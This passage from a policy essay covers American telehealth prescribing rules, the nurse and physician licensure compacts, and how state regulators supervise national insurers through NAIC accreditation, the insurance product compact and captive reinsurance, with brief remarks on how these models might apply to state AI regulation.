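Regulators also suspended a federal rule during the pandemic, and in that case there is strong evidence of harm. Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had bought from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008 made it illegal to prescribe a controlled substance over the internet without at least one in-person examination. It allowed seven exceptions for telemedicine, including one for clinicians with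 a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA did not create that registration for 18 years.

In March 2020 the Drug Enforcement Administration let clinicians prescribe controlled substances to patients they had never met in person, and it later extended the arrangement four times, according to DEA (2026). Two start-ups, Cerebral and Done, built large businesses under these rules. Both sold monthly subscriptions for online mental health care, advertised heavily on social media and offered stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

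According to the Justice Department, Done kept first appointments under half an hour, told clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people who did not qualify for them, and did not pay clinicians for follow-up care. It arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million. Federal prosecutors also found that Cerebral had pushed its clinicians to prescribe more stimulants, partly because patients who received them were more likely to keep paying.

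Pharmacies were the first to cut the companies off. In May 2022, more than two years after the federal rule was relaxed, CVS and Walmart stopped filling the companies' prescriptions for controlled drugs. That same month, Cerebral disclosed that it had received a federal grand jury subpoena and began phasing out those prescriptions. Federal agents arrested Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, in June 2024. The Justice Department called it the first criminal drug distribution case over telemedicine prescribing by a digital health company. A federal jury in California convicted both in November 2025, over five and a half years after the rule was relaxed. Cerebral avoided prosecution by agreeing in November 2024 to pay about $3.65 million.

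No state medical board brought the decisive case against either company. Medical boards could discipline doctors for bad prescriptions, and nursing boards could discipline nurse practitioners, but each board saw only what happened to patients in its own state. State attorneys general had more power over the companies. New York's attorney general made Cerebral pay $740,000 in 2023, but that case was about making subscriptions hard to cancel, not prescribing.

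The suspension made this business much easier to run, because each new patient would otherwise have needed an in-person examination. But it did not make careless prescribing legal. A controlled substance still needed a prescription for a legitimate medical purpose, and the jury convicted He and Brody under drug laws that stayed in force throughout the pandemic.

The DEA published its permanent replacement rule on December 2, 2026. Clinicians will need a special registration to prescribe controlled substances to patients they have never examined in person. A stricter version covers stimulants and other drugs in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled group that doctors can prescribe. It is open only to certain specialists, including psychiatrists, according to *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026). Clinicians must also generally hold a $55 DEA registration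 for each state where they have patients, and obey the laws of both their own state and the patient's. They must check those states' databases of controlled-drug prescriptions, which can show whether a patient is getting the same drug from several doctors.

The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, but keeps the temporary arrangement in place until August 15, according to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). Clinicians who apply by then can keep prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. The in-person examination requirement is therefore still suspended as of December 2026. Telehealth lobbyists say parts of the new rule could make it harder for patients to get their drugs, as Vaidya reports in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (2026).

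### Do these rules protect patients or doctors?

Critics of licensing argue that it mainly protects established doctors from competition, and the Texas case supports them. Teladoc alleged that local doctors' complaints about competition had prompted the board's 2011 letter. The claim never went to trial, but doctors ran the board, the main doctors' associations backed it, and the board could not produce data to support its restriction. The waiver studies also partly support the critics, since the lapsed waivers seem to have separated patients from doctors they already knew. A second licence adds little evidence of a doctor's competence, because American doctors take the same national examinations wherever they practise.

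The second licence, however, gives the patient's state power over the doctor. Without it, a Texan with a complaint about a doctor in Virginia would depend on the Virginia board, which has less reason to care about patients in Texas. This justifies making doctors answer to the patient's state, but not necessarily requiring a full application in every state.

The strongest evidence for rules on prescribing comes from controlled drugs. Ryan Haight died after a doctor prescribed to him without an examination, and the telehealth company Done grew while the examination requirement was suspended. Neither case does much to support the Texas board's rule, because Teladoc's doctors did not prescribe controlled substances. The rule would have blocked telephone calls about sinus infections as well as dangerous drugs. Extra checks make much more sense for drugs that people misuse or resell than for every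 prescription.

### Who the patient's state can reach

Host-state licensing gives a state power over individual clinicians. Kyon Hood, a doctor who joined Teladoc's lawsuit, lived in Virginia but held a Texas licence, so the Texas board could investigate and discipline him much as it could a doctor in Houston. But a state can use this power only if somebody notices a problem. Regulators rarely check where patients are, and many clinicians seem to have kept treating out-of-state patients after their waivers lapsed without being stopped.

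The company is harder for regulators to reach than the clinicians are. Many states forbid businesses owned by non-doctors to practise medicine, so telehealth companies often work through a separate, doctor-owned medical practice. The practice employs or contracts with the clinicians, while the company usually runs the software, advertising and much of the business. At Done, the company's decisions about pay and appointment length drove the prescribing. If a board had suspended one of Done's clinicians, the company could have hired another and kept the same system. With AI prescribing, which Utah is testing, the company may control even more of the decision.

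In January 2025 the DEA proposed requiring telemedicine platforms to hold their own registration, which would have let it act against companies as well as their clinicians. The final rule drops that proposal "at this time". It also drops a proposal to bar clinicians from issuing more than half of their Schedule II prescriptions by telemedicine. From 2028, pharmacies will have to report prescriptions issued under the new registrations, which could let the DEA see national patterns that no single state board can. Clinicians do not have to start filing their own reports until 2032.

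## Did the nurse and physician licensure compacts work?

Under a host-state rule, a clinician who treats patients in ten states needs permission from ten licensing boards. States wrote licensure compacts to make that permission easier to get while leaving the patient's state with power over the clinician. An interstate compact is a contract between states that each enacts as law and that binds them all to common rules. States use compacts for many purposes, including approving some insurance products. For licensed occupations alone, states and territories had passed 423 compact laws by August 2025, according to the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* from ICNLCA, the commission of state officials that runs the nurse compact.

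### One licence for many states

The Nurse Licensure Compact, which began operating in 2000, is based on mutual recognition, meaning that each member state accepts licences issued by the others. For example, a nurse who lives in Columbus, Ohio, might answer a hospital group's telephone advice line. She applies to Ohio's nursing board, because the compact treats the state where she lives as her home state. The board checks that she meets requirements common to all members, including state and federal criminal background checks, and issues a multistate licence. She can then advise a caller in Kentucky, or take a temporary job at a hospital in Texas, without applying for a licence or paying a fee in either state.

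A home-state rule determines whether a nurse may practise in another state, but the compact text published by the Florida Senate requires her to follow the nursing law of the state where the patient is.

Michigan is not a member of the Nurse Licensure Compact, so a nurse with a multistate licence needs a separate Michigan licence to take advice-line calls from there. A nurse who lives in Michigan cannot hold a multistate licence, even if she works in Ohio. DePasquale and Stange (2016), in *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation*, reported that application fees for a licensed nurse ranged from under $50 in Colorado to over $200 in Florida, and that nurses could wait six weeks to start work in California. *Nurse Licensure Compact States in 2026*, a guide by the staffing company DirectShifts, puts the California wait at 8 to 12 weeks.

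If the Ohio nurse moves to Tennessee, she must apply for a Tennessee licence within 60 days. The residence rule limits regulatory arbitrage because she cannot choose a more lenient board without moving. A company can change its legal home far more easily, which is one difficulty with giving an AI system a home state.

### One application, many licences

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which has processed applications since 2017, lets physicians apply for licences through a shared, faster process, but each state still issues its own. The compact's commission (IMLCC) described the process to California's osteopathic medical board in *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026).

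Suppose a cardiologist in Cincinnati wants to see patients by video in Kentucky, Indiana, West Virginia and Tennessee. She first names a state of principal licence, which will vouch for her. She must already hold a full licence there and either live there, do at least a quarter of her work there, have an employer there or claim it as her residence for federal income tax. She chooses Ohio and pays $700, of which $400 goes to the commission and $300 to Ohio's board.

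Ohio then checks her against nine standards. She must have accredited training and specialty certification, and must have passed each stage of the national licensing exam within three attempts. She must also have a clean criminal, disciplinary and controlled-drug record, face no current investigation and pass an FBI background check. A doctor who doesn't meet the standards can still apply to each state in the ordinary way.

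If she passes, Ohio issues a letter of qualification, which takes 38 days on average. The four other states rely on the letter instead of checking her credentials again. Doctors receive all the licences they requested an average of 22 days after that. Each state charges its own fee, from $35 to $895 according to Physicians Thrive, a financial advice site for doctors. Including the $700, her four licences cost between $840 and $4,280. She must renew each licence and meet each state's continuing education rules.

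The $300 payment helps prevent free-riding, because the applicant pays Ohio for checks that four other states rely on. The commission has never charged member states a fee, whereas states in the nurse compact pay $6,000 a year, according to Brookings' *Nurse licensure compacts before, during, and after COVID*.

Psychologists use a third design, the Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact, or PSYPACT. A psychologist with a licence in a member state applies to PSYPACT's commission for authority to treat patients by video in all the others. A separate authorisation allows up to 30 days a year of in-person work in each state. Neither is a licence, so a psychologist who wants to open an office in another state still needs a licence there. By August 2025, 43 states and territories had enacted PSYPACT.

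### Why nursing boards rewrote their compact

The original nurse compact had no common entry requirements, so each member had to accept nurses licensed under any other member's standards. Kansas's attorney general concluded in 1999 that the state could not legally join. If another member decided that "a correspondence course in aroma therapy" was enough for a licence, Kansas would have to accept those nurses. Ohio's nursing board stayed out partly because Ohio refused licences to people convicted of crimes such as murder and rape, while most member states had no rule as strict.

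Both objections appear in ProPublica's 2010 investigation *Troubled nurses skip from state to state under compact*, which also looked at how the compact handled misconduct. Its reporters reviewed disciplinary records from five member states and found four dozen nurses who kept a clean home-state licence for months or longer after another member state had barred them.

One of them, Craig Peske, lost his job at a Wisconsin hospital in 2007 for stealing the painkiller Dilaudid. Hospital officials reported him to the state's nursing regulators and the police, but his licence stayed active and he used it to get a job in North Carolina. He lost that job too, in April 2008, after refusing a drug test. North Carolina banned him six months later. Wisconsin did not revoke his multistate licence until January 2009, so for about three more months he could have worked in any other member state.

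Fourteen states joined the compact in its first two years, and then growth slowed. ICNLCA attributes the slowdown to worries about the missing background checks. In 2013 and 2014 the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which had created the compact, redrafted it with uniform requirements. Among other things, applicants must pass a criminal background check, have no felony conviction and not be in a treatment programme that their board accepts in place of discipline. Nurses who do not qualify can still apply for a single-state licence.

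Because a compact is a contract, each legislature had to pass the new text. It took effect in July 2017, when North Carolina became the 26th state to enact it, and began operating in January 2018. Nine more states joined over the next two years, according to Brookings. Kansas is now a member, and Ohio joined in 2023. Higher common standards therefore seem to have brought in states that had stayed out of the looser compact, though the change took about five years from redrafting to launch.

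### Who can investigate and who can revoke

Suppose the Columbus nurse gives a caller in Kentucky dangerous advice. Kentucky's board can investigate her and take away her permission to practise in Kentucky under her Ohio licence, but it cannot revoke the licence itself. The version of the compact that the Minnesota Senate considered requires Kentucky to report its action promptly to a shared database, whose administrator must promptly tell Ohio.

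Ohio then decides under its own law whether to discipline the nurse. If it restricts her multistate licence, she loses her privilege to work in every other member state for as long as the order lasts, under the compact as Wisconsin enacted it. The same happens if Ohio sends her to a treatment programme instead. If Ohio does nothing, she can keep working in Indiana or Texas unless those states act against her.

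The Cincinnati cardiologist holds a separate Kentucky licence, so Kentucky can revoke it directly. If Ohio, her state of principal licence, suspends or revokes her licence, the medical compact automatically gives her other compact licences the same status. If Kentucky suspends or revokes her licence, her licences in the other compact states are suspended for 90 days while their boards look into the case, though a board can lift its own suspension early. The compact also lets boards share investigative files they could not share before, according to the American Medical Association's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (2020).

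By the end of July 2026, boards had taken 346 disciplinary actions against 175 of the 65,558 doctors who had used the medical compact. That is about two actions per disciplined doctor, as one would expect when a case in one state affects licences in others.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The nurse compact had 43 member jurisdictions in April 2026, according to Advantis Medical's *Compact Nursing License States Map* (2026). In 2019, about 1.47 million nurses, or 55 per cent of those in member states, held a multistate licence. DirectShifts lists California, New York, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Oregon, Nevada, Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C., as non-members.

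The medical compact has 44 states, Washington, D.C., and Guam as members, and 41 of the states were issuing licences through it in late October 2026, according to the staffing firm CompHealth (2026). Doctors have obtained more than 220,000 licences through it. Most took only one or two, but 14 per cent took seven or more. North Carolina, New Mexico and Alaska have joined since IMLCC (2025) listed the members in April 2025. California, New York, Massachusetts, Oregon, South Carolina and Virginia remain outside.

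Seven of the ten jurisdictions outside the nurse compact have joined the medical one, probably in part because the two are designed differently. A state in the nurse compact recognises nurses licensed by other member states, so it gives up their licence fees and has no say over who gets those licences. In the medical compact, a state still issues every licence and collects every fee. Brookings lists lost revenue, weaker standards, poor disciplinary oversight and lost sovereignty among nursing boards' objections.

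Nurses' unions have been the other main opponents. They fear that an influx of travelling nurses will hold down wages and weaken their bargaining power. Oregon gave up an attempt to join in 2016 after its nurses' association objected. Michigan's House passed a bill to join in 2025 over the opposition of the Michigan Nurses Association and National Nurses United, and the bill was waiting in the Senate that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has repeatedly put the nurse compact in the state budget, and the legislature has left it out. As of August 2025, neither California nor New York had joined a compact for any licensed occupation.

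Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, several states have passed shield laws to protect clinicians who provide abortions or gender-affirming care from penalties in states that ban them. Some states now worry that, under the medical compact, a doctor licensed in both kinds of state could be automatically suspended at home because of an order from a state with a ban. IMLCC says that boards have not disciplined any doctor for conduct that another state's medical law governed, and have not opened any joint investigation into such care. That record is reassuring, but the suspension rule remains in the compact.

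### Did more clinicians work across state lines?

DePasquale and Stange tested whether the nurse compact increased the supply of nurses, using data on 1.8 million health workers between 1990 and 2012. They compared nurses in states that had joined with nurses in states that had not, which was possible because states joined in different years. But a state might join because its hospitals were already short of staff, which would distort that comparison, so they also compared nurses with other health workers in the same states, such as doctors and medical assistants, whom the compact did not cover.

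Joining the nurse compact made no clear difference to how many nurses worked, how long they worked or what they earned. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.6 percentage points in the share of nurses in the labour force. Nurses who live near another member state should gain the most, so DePasquale and Stange also looked at 189 counties on state borders. Nurses there were no more likely to work in another member state once both states had joined. Hospitals did not employ measurably more nurses either. Some versions of the border analysis showed longer hours. Young nurses without children may have moved more often, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

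One explanation is that the compact removed only a small obstacle. Before the compact, a licensed nurse who moved did not have to retake the national examination, and she paid at most about $250 and waited at most about six weeks for a new licence. Johnson and Kleiner (2018) support this explanation in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* They found that members of 22 occupations licensed in every state moved between states 28 per cent less often than other workers. Much of that gap had other causes. Hairdressers and lawyers, for example, lose their clients when they move. After Johnson and Kleiner adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank to 5 per cent. It was 7 per cent for occupations with state-specific examinations and 2 per cent for those with only national ones. Nurses and doctors both take national examinations, so the lower figure is probably the better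 guide for them. In the published version, Johnson and Kleiner (2020) also conclude that licensing explains only a small part of the long decline in moves between states.

Shakya, Ghosh and Norris found a larger effect. In their study, which Brookings cites, nurses in the compact were 11 per cent more likely to move to and work in other member states. DePasquale and Stange's data end six years before the new compact began and include no measure of nursing by telephone or video, so their results cannot show whether the nurse in Columbus now takes more calls from Kentucky.

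The physician compact has clearer effects, though they look modest. *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, 2023) used Medicare data and the different dates on which states joined, and found a 3 per cent increase in out-of-state practices among doctors whose main state had joined. *Healthcare across Boundaries* (Zhou, Li and Burtch, 2022) found that doctors in states that joined obtained more licences and earned more from Medicare.

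The commission goes further, advertising the Deyo study as showing that the compact is twice as effective at attracting doctors as anything else a state can do. IMLCC's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact FY2025 Annual Report* reports that 37 per cent of new licences in member states in 2024 came through the compact, but also that applications rose by only about 10 per cent. If both figures are right, roughly three quarters of compact licences went to doctors who would have obtained one anyway, and for them the compact mainly saved time. In North Carolina, which began using the compact in January 2026, nearly 1,400 doctors applied in five months and licences took less than 10 days on average, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *IMLC’s impact on NC* (2026).

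Some states have gone further than either compact by recognising doctors' licences from any other state. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, found that the share of working-age people with a personal doctor or other regular provider rose by 6 percentage points after states made this change. That is a large gain for a licensing reform, so it needs confirmation. They also found that some of these states limited the benefit by requiring doctors to become state residents first.

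### Do compacts lower standards to those of the weakest member?

None of these studies of supply and migration measured harm to patients, and there is little evidence on health. One state-level study, *The relationship of nursing practice laws to suicide and homicide rates*, found that states in the nurse compact had lower suicide and homicide rates between 2012 and 2016. Letting nurses work across state lines seems unlikely to prevent murders, so the pattern probably reflects other differences between the states.

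The main evidence on safety comes from disciplinary records. *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License* (Zhong, Martin and Alexander, 2022) covered 4.8 million nurses in 2019. Boards disciplined 0.11 per cent of nurses with a multistate licence, compared with 0.23 per cent of nurses in non-member states and 0.40 per cent of nurses in member states who held only a single-state licence. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the compact does not put patients at greater risk. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which created the compact, ran the study.

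Those rates show that the entry requirements select nurses with clean records, but they are much weaker evidence of how the compact affects patients. A nurse with a conviction or a disciplinary history may not qualify for a multistate licence, so she ends up in the single-state group and raises its rate. Comparing all nurses in member states with all nurses elsewhere avoids that problem, and those rates were almost identical, at 0.24 and 0.23 per cent.

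Zhong and colleagues also report that boards disciplined 155 multistate nurses, or 0.01 per cent of them, for violations in a state other than their own. But they did not know how many multistate nurses had worked in another state. If one in ten had, the rate among those nurses would be about 0.11 per cent, the same as the overall discipline rate for multistate nurses.

Disciplinary records also depend on how hard boards look for misconduct. ProPublica found that ten member states had disciplined three or fewer visiting nurses in a decade. A board that rarely investigates will have a low discipline rate no matter how its nurses behave, just as lenient bank examiners gave the same banks better ratings than strict examiners did.

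Genell Lee, then head of Alabama's nursing board, raised a broader objection in 2010. She argued that a mistake by a state with its own licensing system affects only that state, while a mistake by a compact member affects every member. Alabama has since joined the nurse compact. The medical compact faces the same risk when a state wrongly certifies a doctor. By August 2026, states had found 88 of about 132,700 letter applications to be invalid, but that figure excludes undetected errors.

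But staying out of a compact does not keep out nurses disciplined elsewhere. California's nursing board found in 2010 that 3,500 nurses with clean California licences had been punished by other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hundreds of nurses have been punished by other states* (2010). Hundreds of them had lost a licence elsewhere. Officials estimated that as many as 2,000 would face discipline in California, more than the state had sanctioned in the previous four years.

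The 2018 rewrite largely resolved the objection about entry standards, since a state can no longer issue multistate licences on easier terms than the others. It did less about enforcement. The home board still decides whether to act on a report from another state, and the compact sets no deadline for deciding. Joey Ridenour, who chaired the original compact's national board, acknowledged in 2010 that joining the compact would not make a lax state stricter.

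## How do fifty insurance regulators supervise national insurers?

Insurance regulators also depend on one another's enforcement, with far more money at stake, and since 1990 they have inspected one another to reduce the risk of a lax state. The United States has no national insurance regulator. Each state has its own insurance department, and the departments divide the work of overseeing companies that sell in every state. Each state regulates the prices and sales of policies sold there, while the state that chartered an insurer, its home state, is mostly responsible for checking that it has enough money to pay its claims.

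### Why insurance stayed with the states

In the 1860s states taxed policies from out-of-state insurers much more heavily than local ones. Fire insurers challenged the states' power over them in a test case involving Samuel Paul, a Virginia agent who sold policies for New York companies without a licence. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Supreme Court held that an insurance contract was not an article of commerce, so the Commerce Clause did not stop a state from taxing or regulating insurers based elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Congress arguably had no power over insurance either, as Webel and Cobb (2005) explain in *Insurance Regulation*, a history written for Congress.

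A corruption scandal led to the end of that doctrine. Missouri tried to hold down fire insurance prices in 1922, and insurers bribed the Pendergast political machine to keep them up. After Missouri's attorney general discovered the bribery in 1939, federal prosecutors brought antitrust charges against the largest of the bureaus that insurers used to set prices together. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), four of the seven Justices who took part held that an insurer doing much of its business across state lines is engaged in interstate commerce, and that Congress can regulate it.

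State officials feared losing their insurance taxes and laws, and insurers feared losing their bureaus. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which all the state regulators belong, drafted a bill to undo the decision. Nine months after the ruling, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which closely followed the NAIC's draft.

The act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), declares state regulation of insurance to be in the public interest and tells courts not to treat Congress's silence as a barrier to it. That frees state insurance laws from the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit that pork producers invoked against California. The act also reverses ordinary preemption, so a general federal statute does not override a state insurance law unless it "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Federal antitrust law applies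 to insurance only where states do not regulate it, though it always forbids boycotts and coercion. Within a year, 37 states had passed insurance pricing laws modelled on an NAIC text, and by 1951 every state had one. Congress ended most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers in 2021.

State AI laws have no such shield, so the dormant Commerce Clause and ordinary preemption both apply to them.

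Congress has also taken back some authority over insurance from the states. It created Medicare, put employers' benefit plans mainly under federal law in 1974, and in the 1980s let groups of businesses insure one another's liability through companies called risk retention groups. Federal law exempts these groups from most regulation outside the state that charters them, which is almost a pure home-state rule. The groups collected $250 million in premiums in 1988 and $2.1 billion in 2004.

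### Who supervises what

A life insurer chartered in Iowa needs a licence from Ohio before it can sell a policy to a teacher in Columbus. Ohio approves the wording of the policy, regulates the advertising and deals with the teacher's complaints. Many states must also approve car and home insurance prices in advance, but states do not do this for life insurance.

Iowa does most of the checking on whether the insurer can pay its claims. The insurer prepares quarterly and annual accounts under statutory accounting, a deliberately cautious set of rules, and files them with Iowa, every other state where it does business and the NAIC. Ohio may make its own assessment but can rely heavily on Iowa's examinations and the NAIC's analysis. This avoids a lot of repeated work, because the insurer has one balance sheet however many states it sells in. Two of the largest states, New York and California,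 don't fully accept the arrangement and have long applied their own solvency rules to every insurer doing business there.

If an Iowa-based insurer fails, each state's guaranty fund pays its own residents' claims, up to a limit, with money from the surviving insurers in that state. Insurers in Ohio therefore pay part of the cost of poor supervision in Iowa. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, found that these charges also lead healthy property insurers to sell less in states where other insurers have failed.

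The NAIC provides most of the rules and services the departments share. It is a private association, which first met in 1871 to agree on a common form for insurers' accounts, and it had no permanent support office until 1968. By 2003 it had 422 authorised staff positions and a budget of $54 million. It sets the accounting rules, analyses insurers' accounts for early signs of trouble, and runs an electronic system for filing prices and policy forms. It also drafts model laws, which have no force until a state legislature enacts them and which a state may change or ignore.

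Insurers pay for much of this. In 2003 their filing fees supplied 42 per cent of the NAIC's revenue, while the states contributed about 3 per cent of its budget. This avoids free-riding, since no state has to pay for analysis that all the others use. But it also makes the NAIC financially dependent on the companies its members regulate. In *Insurance Regulation in the United States*, Randall (1999) objected that the NAIC, a private body close to the industry, had eroded federalism by coming to act in many ways like a federal agency.

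### Why regulators began to inspect one another

For years about four insurers failed annually. In 1983 the number jumped to 15, and it stayed in double digits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Insolvencies Soaring; Early ‘80s Price-Slashing Spree Blamed*. Two failures were especially large. Liquidators estimated eventual losses of about $2 billion for Transit, which failed in 1985, and $1.5 billion for Mission, which failed in 1987, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

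State supervision was slow. GAO's *Insurance Regulation* reported in 1989 that insurers filed their annual accounts two months after the year ended and that states could take another six weeks to three months to review them. Thirty-five states did not require an independent accountant to check the figures. Most states required an on-site examination only once every three to five years, and each could take years to finish. These delays held up state action in the two largest property insurance failures of the decade.

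A congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988. Representative John Dingell's subcommittee later blamed them on poor management, fraud and ineffective state regulation, according to the Cato Institute's *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, and Insurance Solvency Regulation*. The threat of a federal takeover was now serious. The NAIC began work on standards for state departments in September 1988, adopted them in June 1989 and started certifying departments a year later. In a briefing for legislators, the NAIC calls accreditation a "key defense against federal intrusion".

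### What accreditation checks

To earn accreditation, a department must first show that its state has the required laws. NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) lists 22 legal standards for ordinary insurers. The state must be able to examine a company's books and question its staff under oath whenever it sees the need. It must require a minimum amount of capital, with more for riskier business, and stop a property insurer from retaining any single risk larger than a tenth of its capital. Other standards cover reserves, investments, dealings within a corporate group and guaranty funds. The standards now also require yearly audits by independent accountants, which 35 states did not require in the 1980s. For many standards, the state's law must be "substantially similar" to an NAIC model, which makes these voluntary models close to compulsory.

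The programme also examines whether a department uses its powers. Reviewers check that it has enough qualified staff and a system for giving priority to troubled insurers, and that it acts promptly on bad findings. The department must share confidential information and its examination reports with other states. It must also follow written procedures when it licenses a new insurer or lets an existing one move its legal home to the state.

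Each accredited state insurance department undergoes a full accreditation review every five years and a lighter check each year. For the full review, the department first completes a detailed self-assessment. A team of three to eight specialists, paid by the NAIC, then spends three to five days on site, where it interviews staff and reads the files on selected insurers, including examiners' working papers. A committee of regulators from other states decides the outcome in private. It can put an accredited state on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

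The law does not require a state to be accredited, but without accreditation it loses other states' trust in its examinations. Accredited states require periodic examinations of all the insurers they license, but they may accept a report from an insurer's home state instead if that state's department was accredited at the time. If Iowa lost its accreditation, every other state could insist on examining Iowa's insurers itself. Those insurers would have a strong reason to press Iowa's legislature for whatever law it needed to regain accreditation, or to move their charters to another state.

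This pressure works well on most states, but a state with a market as large as New York's can delay joining. New York was the only state outside the programme in 2005 and did not earn accreditation until 2009, as Insurance Journal's *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners’ Group* (2009) reported. By January 2026 all fifty states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands held accreditation.

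Universal accreditation is an achievement, since it put similar solvency laws on the books in every state without an act of Congress. It is harder to interpret as evidence of quality. Because every state passes the review, Ohio cannot use the results to identify the weakest home regulators, and the officials who judge each state will later have their own states reviewed. The NAIC also does not claim that the states are identical, and its standards allow for differences in staff, technology and local industry.

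The standards also change slowly. A new legal requirement normally takes at least four years. The process includes hearings, a year of public exposure and several votes, two of which need 60 per cent support. For insurers' use of AI, the NAIC chose a model bulletin, which is quicker.

### One filing for many states

Accreditation deals with solvency and leaves each state in charge of the policies sold there, so a company with a new annuity might need dozens of separate approvals. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, which began operating in 2006, replaces them with one. An insurer files a life, annuity, disability or long-term care product with the compact's office, whose staff check it against uniform standards the member states have adopted. Once they approve the product, the company can sell it in any member state named in the filing.

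Members keep their filing fees and their control over solvency, agents and sales conduct. A state can also opt out of a uniform standard if its commissioner finds that local needs outweigh the benefits of a national rule. Forty-five states joined, with Delaware the last in 2021. In 2024 the compact covered 46 jurisdictions, including Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and had approved over 12,000 products, according to NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024), a set of proposals from the national association of state legislatures. Members accounted for more than 70 per cent of national premiums for these products. California and New York, which have also stayed out of the nurse and physician compacts, are not members.

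South Carolina helped found the compact and became the first state to leave it. The dispute concerned long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. Insurers had set early prices too low, and many have since sought steep increases for elderly customers who cannot easily switch. The compact's rules let its office approve increases of less than 15 per cent, but a new South Carolina law required the state's own insurance director to rule on every such request. Members voted in December 2021 to keep the compact's rule, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022), and South Carolina repealed its membership in May 2022.

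To leave the Insurance Compact, a state only has to pass a repealing statute, and South Carolina's took effect on the day the governor signed it. Products already approved under the compact could stay on sale there, according to the compact's *Filer Announcement*. Hilton (2022), in *ACLI 'disappointed' by South Carolina decision to leave compact*, saw no sign that other states would leave, and two years later none had.

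In Colorado, a life insurance policy approved through the compact excluded suicide for the first two years, while state law allowed such an exclusion for only one. In 2020 the state's supreme court ruled that the compact's standard could not override the statute, because the legislature could not give that power to an interstate commission without Congress's consent. The compact's supporters argue that Congress consented by implication in 2006, when it allowed Washington, D.C., to join. Any compact that lets a commission write detailed rules for AI would face the same question about consent.

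### Moving liabilities to lenient states

Accreditation rests on the assumption that an insurer's home state has reason to be careful, but life insurers found a way to bring in another state that had less reason for care.

In 2000 the NAIC adopted a rule that made insurers hold much larger reserves against new term life policies, and in 2003 it did the same for a type of universal life policy. Insurers thought the amounts excessive. In 2002 South Carolina passed a law that let them set up subsidiaries known as captives, mainly to take over liabilities from the company that had sold the policies. Captives could use looser accounting and did not have to meet the usual capital requirements. Vermont required them to hold only $250,000 of equity. Customers kept the same policies from the same company, but part of what the company owed them no longer appeared on its balance sheet.

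Koijen and Yogo (2016) found in *Shadow Insurance* that the liabilities American life insurers had passed to lightly regulated affiliates, in other states or offshore, grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Only 78 companies used these affiliates and 443 did not, but the 78 had about half the market. By 2012 they had moved 25 cents of every dollar insured to the affiliates, up from 2 cents in 2002. MetLife's main New York company had passed a net $39.1 billion to reinsurers, nearly three times its own capital. Most of MetLife's reinsurance stayed within the group.

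A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows how this weakens an insurer. In the model, regulatory capital equals assets minus expected claims times a safety factor. If the factor is 1.5, a company with $160 million of assets and $100 million of expected claims has $10 million of capital. It then moves $40 million of claims and $40 million of assets to a captive in a state that applies no safety factor. The company now has $120 million of assets against $60 million of claims, so its reported capital rises to $30 million, although the group's total assets and expected claims haven't changed. It can use the extra $20 million to support new policies with another $40 million of expected claims. The group then has $200 million of assets against $140 million of expected claims, when the original rule would have required $210 million.

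The state that licenses an insurer's captive gains jobs and taxes but bears little of the risk. If the captive fails, the insurer that sold the policies must cover the claims, and if it can't, the guaranty funds of the states where its customers live step in. A captive's accounts were confidential, even from regulators in those states. South Carolina served its own interests by insisting on ruling on every long-term care price increase for its residents while offering other states' insurers an easier place to keep their liabilities.

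Koijen and Yogo estimate that using captives cut the average participating company's life insurance prices by about 10 per cent and raised annual sales across the industry by $6.8 billion. But they also estimate that it multiplied the average participating company's chance of default over ten years by 3.5. The expected loss came to $14.4 billion, or 26 per cent of what the state guaranty funds could pay.

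The risk estimates depend on the assumptions that captives had no real equity and that the liabilities they took on were as risky as the rest. Iowa published the accounts of eight captives, which provide some evidence for the first assumption. Under the rules for ordinary insurers, the eight had combined equity of minus $2.7 billion in 2014. Still, Koijen and Yogo conclude that they cannot tell whether captives mainly added risk or mainly avoided reserve rules that were too strict.

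The NAIC has closed part of this loophole. Since 2016 its accreditation standards have covered captives that reinsure the two types of life policy, but they exempt policies that insurers had moved by the end of 2014. A similar rule for long-term care insurance still had no start date in January 2026. Accreditation therefore restrained the lenient states, but only for new business and about fourteen years after South Carolina's law.

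### How strict price control crosses state lines

A state can also shift costs to other states without attracting any companies. Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, studied insurers' requests to change home insurance prices between 2009 and 2019. They compared the increase each insurer calculated it needed with the increase it received, and ranked the states by the gap. They then compared the same insurers across strict and lenient states.

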